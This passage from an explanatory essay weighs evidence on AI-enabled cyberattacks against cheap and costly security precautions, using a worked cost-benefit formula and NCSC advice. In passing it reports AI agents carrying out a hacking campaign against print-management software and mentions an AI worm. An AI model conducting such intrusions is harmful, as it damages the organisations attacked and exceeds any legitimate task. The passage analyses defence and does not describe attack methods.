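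But the 88% describes how attackers got in, not whether AI helped them. The AI agents' campaign against print-management software would count as an attack on a public-facing application, and so would a break-in by a person using an old script. The figure could still be 88% if AI did most of the hacking, provided that AI attacked the same weak points, which it probably would because they are the easiest ways in.

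Horne combines the two arguments in NCSC's *Cyber chief*, which warns that years of "tech on the cheap" have left weaknesses that AI can now find and exploit. On this view, Beaumont is right about what needs fixing, and AI has made fixing it more urgent, as the agencies argue. Beaumont's complaint still applies to a company that responds to a report of an AI worm by buying a product marketed against AI threats while leaving its old server online.

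### Why a small change can justify a cheap precaution

People often ask whether a report is convincing enough to act on, as if there were one threshold. The threshold depends on what the action costs. A precaution is worth its price if:

cost of the precaution < probability of a break-in × share of the risk it removes × loss from a break-in

Suppose a serious break-in would cost a small company £1 million, and a precaution that costs £12,000 a year would halve the risk. If the yearly chance of a break-in is 2%, the precaution saves £10,000 a year on average, so it isn't quite worth buying. If new evidence raises the chance to 3%, the precaution saves £15,000 a year on average, so it is. The increase of one percentage point changes the right decision, even though the company still thinks a break-in is very unlikely.

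The same evidence would not justify a £200,000 rebuild of the company's network that also halved the risk, because the rebuild would pay for itself only if the yearly chance were above 40%. Jaguar Land Rover, a much bigger company, reported direct costs of about £196 million from an attack in 2025. For a company with that much to lose, the same rebuild would be worthwhile at a yearly chance of just over 0.2%.

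Many of the NCSC's recommendations are cheap, such as disconnecting systems that don't need the internet, using passkeys or a second login step, keeping tested backups and removing software that its maker no longer supports. The NCSC concedes that none of this is new, but that strengthens the case for it, because the measures also protect against attackers who don't use AI. A company that adopts them benefits even if the warnings about AI turn out to be exaggerated. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* also argues that organisations that act early will be better able to keep running during an incident.

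Other recommendations cost more, such as the NCSC's advice to install fixes on internet-facing systems within hours instead of days. For a small company, this might mean paying someone to be on call at weekends, and it leaves less time to check that an update won't break anything. An unsupported press claim with a ratio of 1.2 shouldn't persuade anyone to do that. The 12 successes in 12 runs reported by a government institute with nothing to sell are a much better reason to follow the advice.

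Precautions that take a long time have to start before the evidence is complete. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace a system that it can no longer patch, and open-weight models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra arrive in the middle of 2027. The hospital would not finish in time even if it started now. If it waited for the first confirmed attack on another hospital, it could estimate the risk much better, but it would have too little time left to replace the system.
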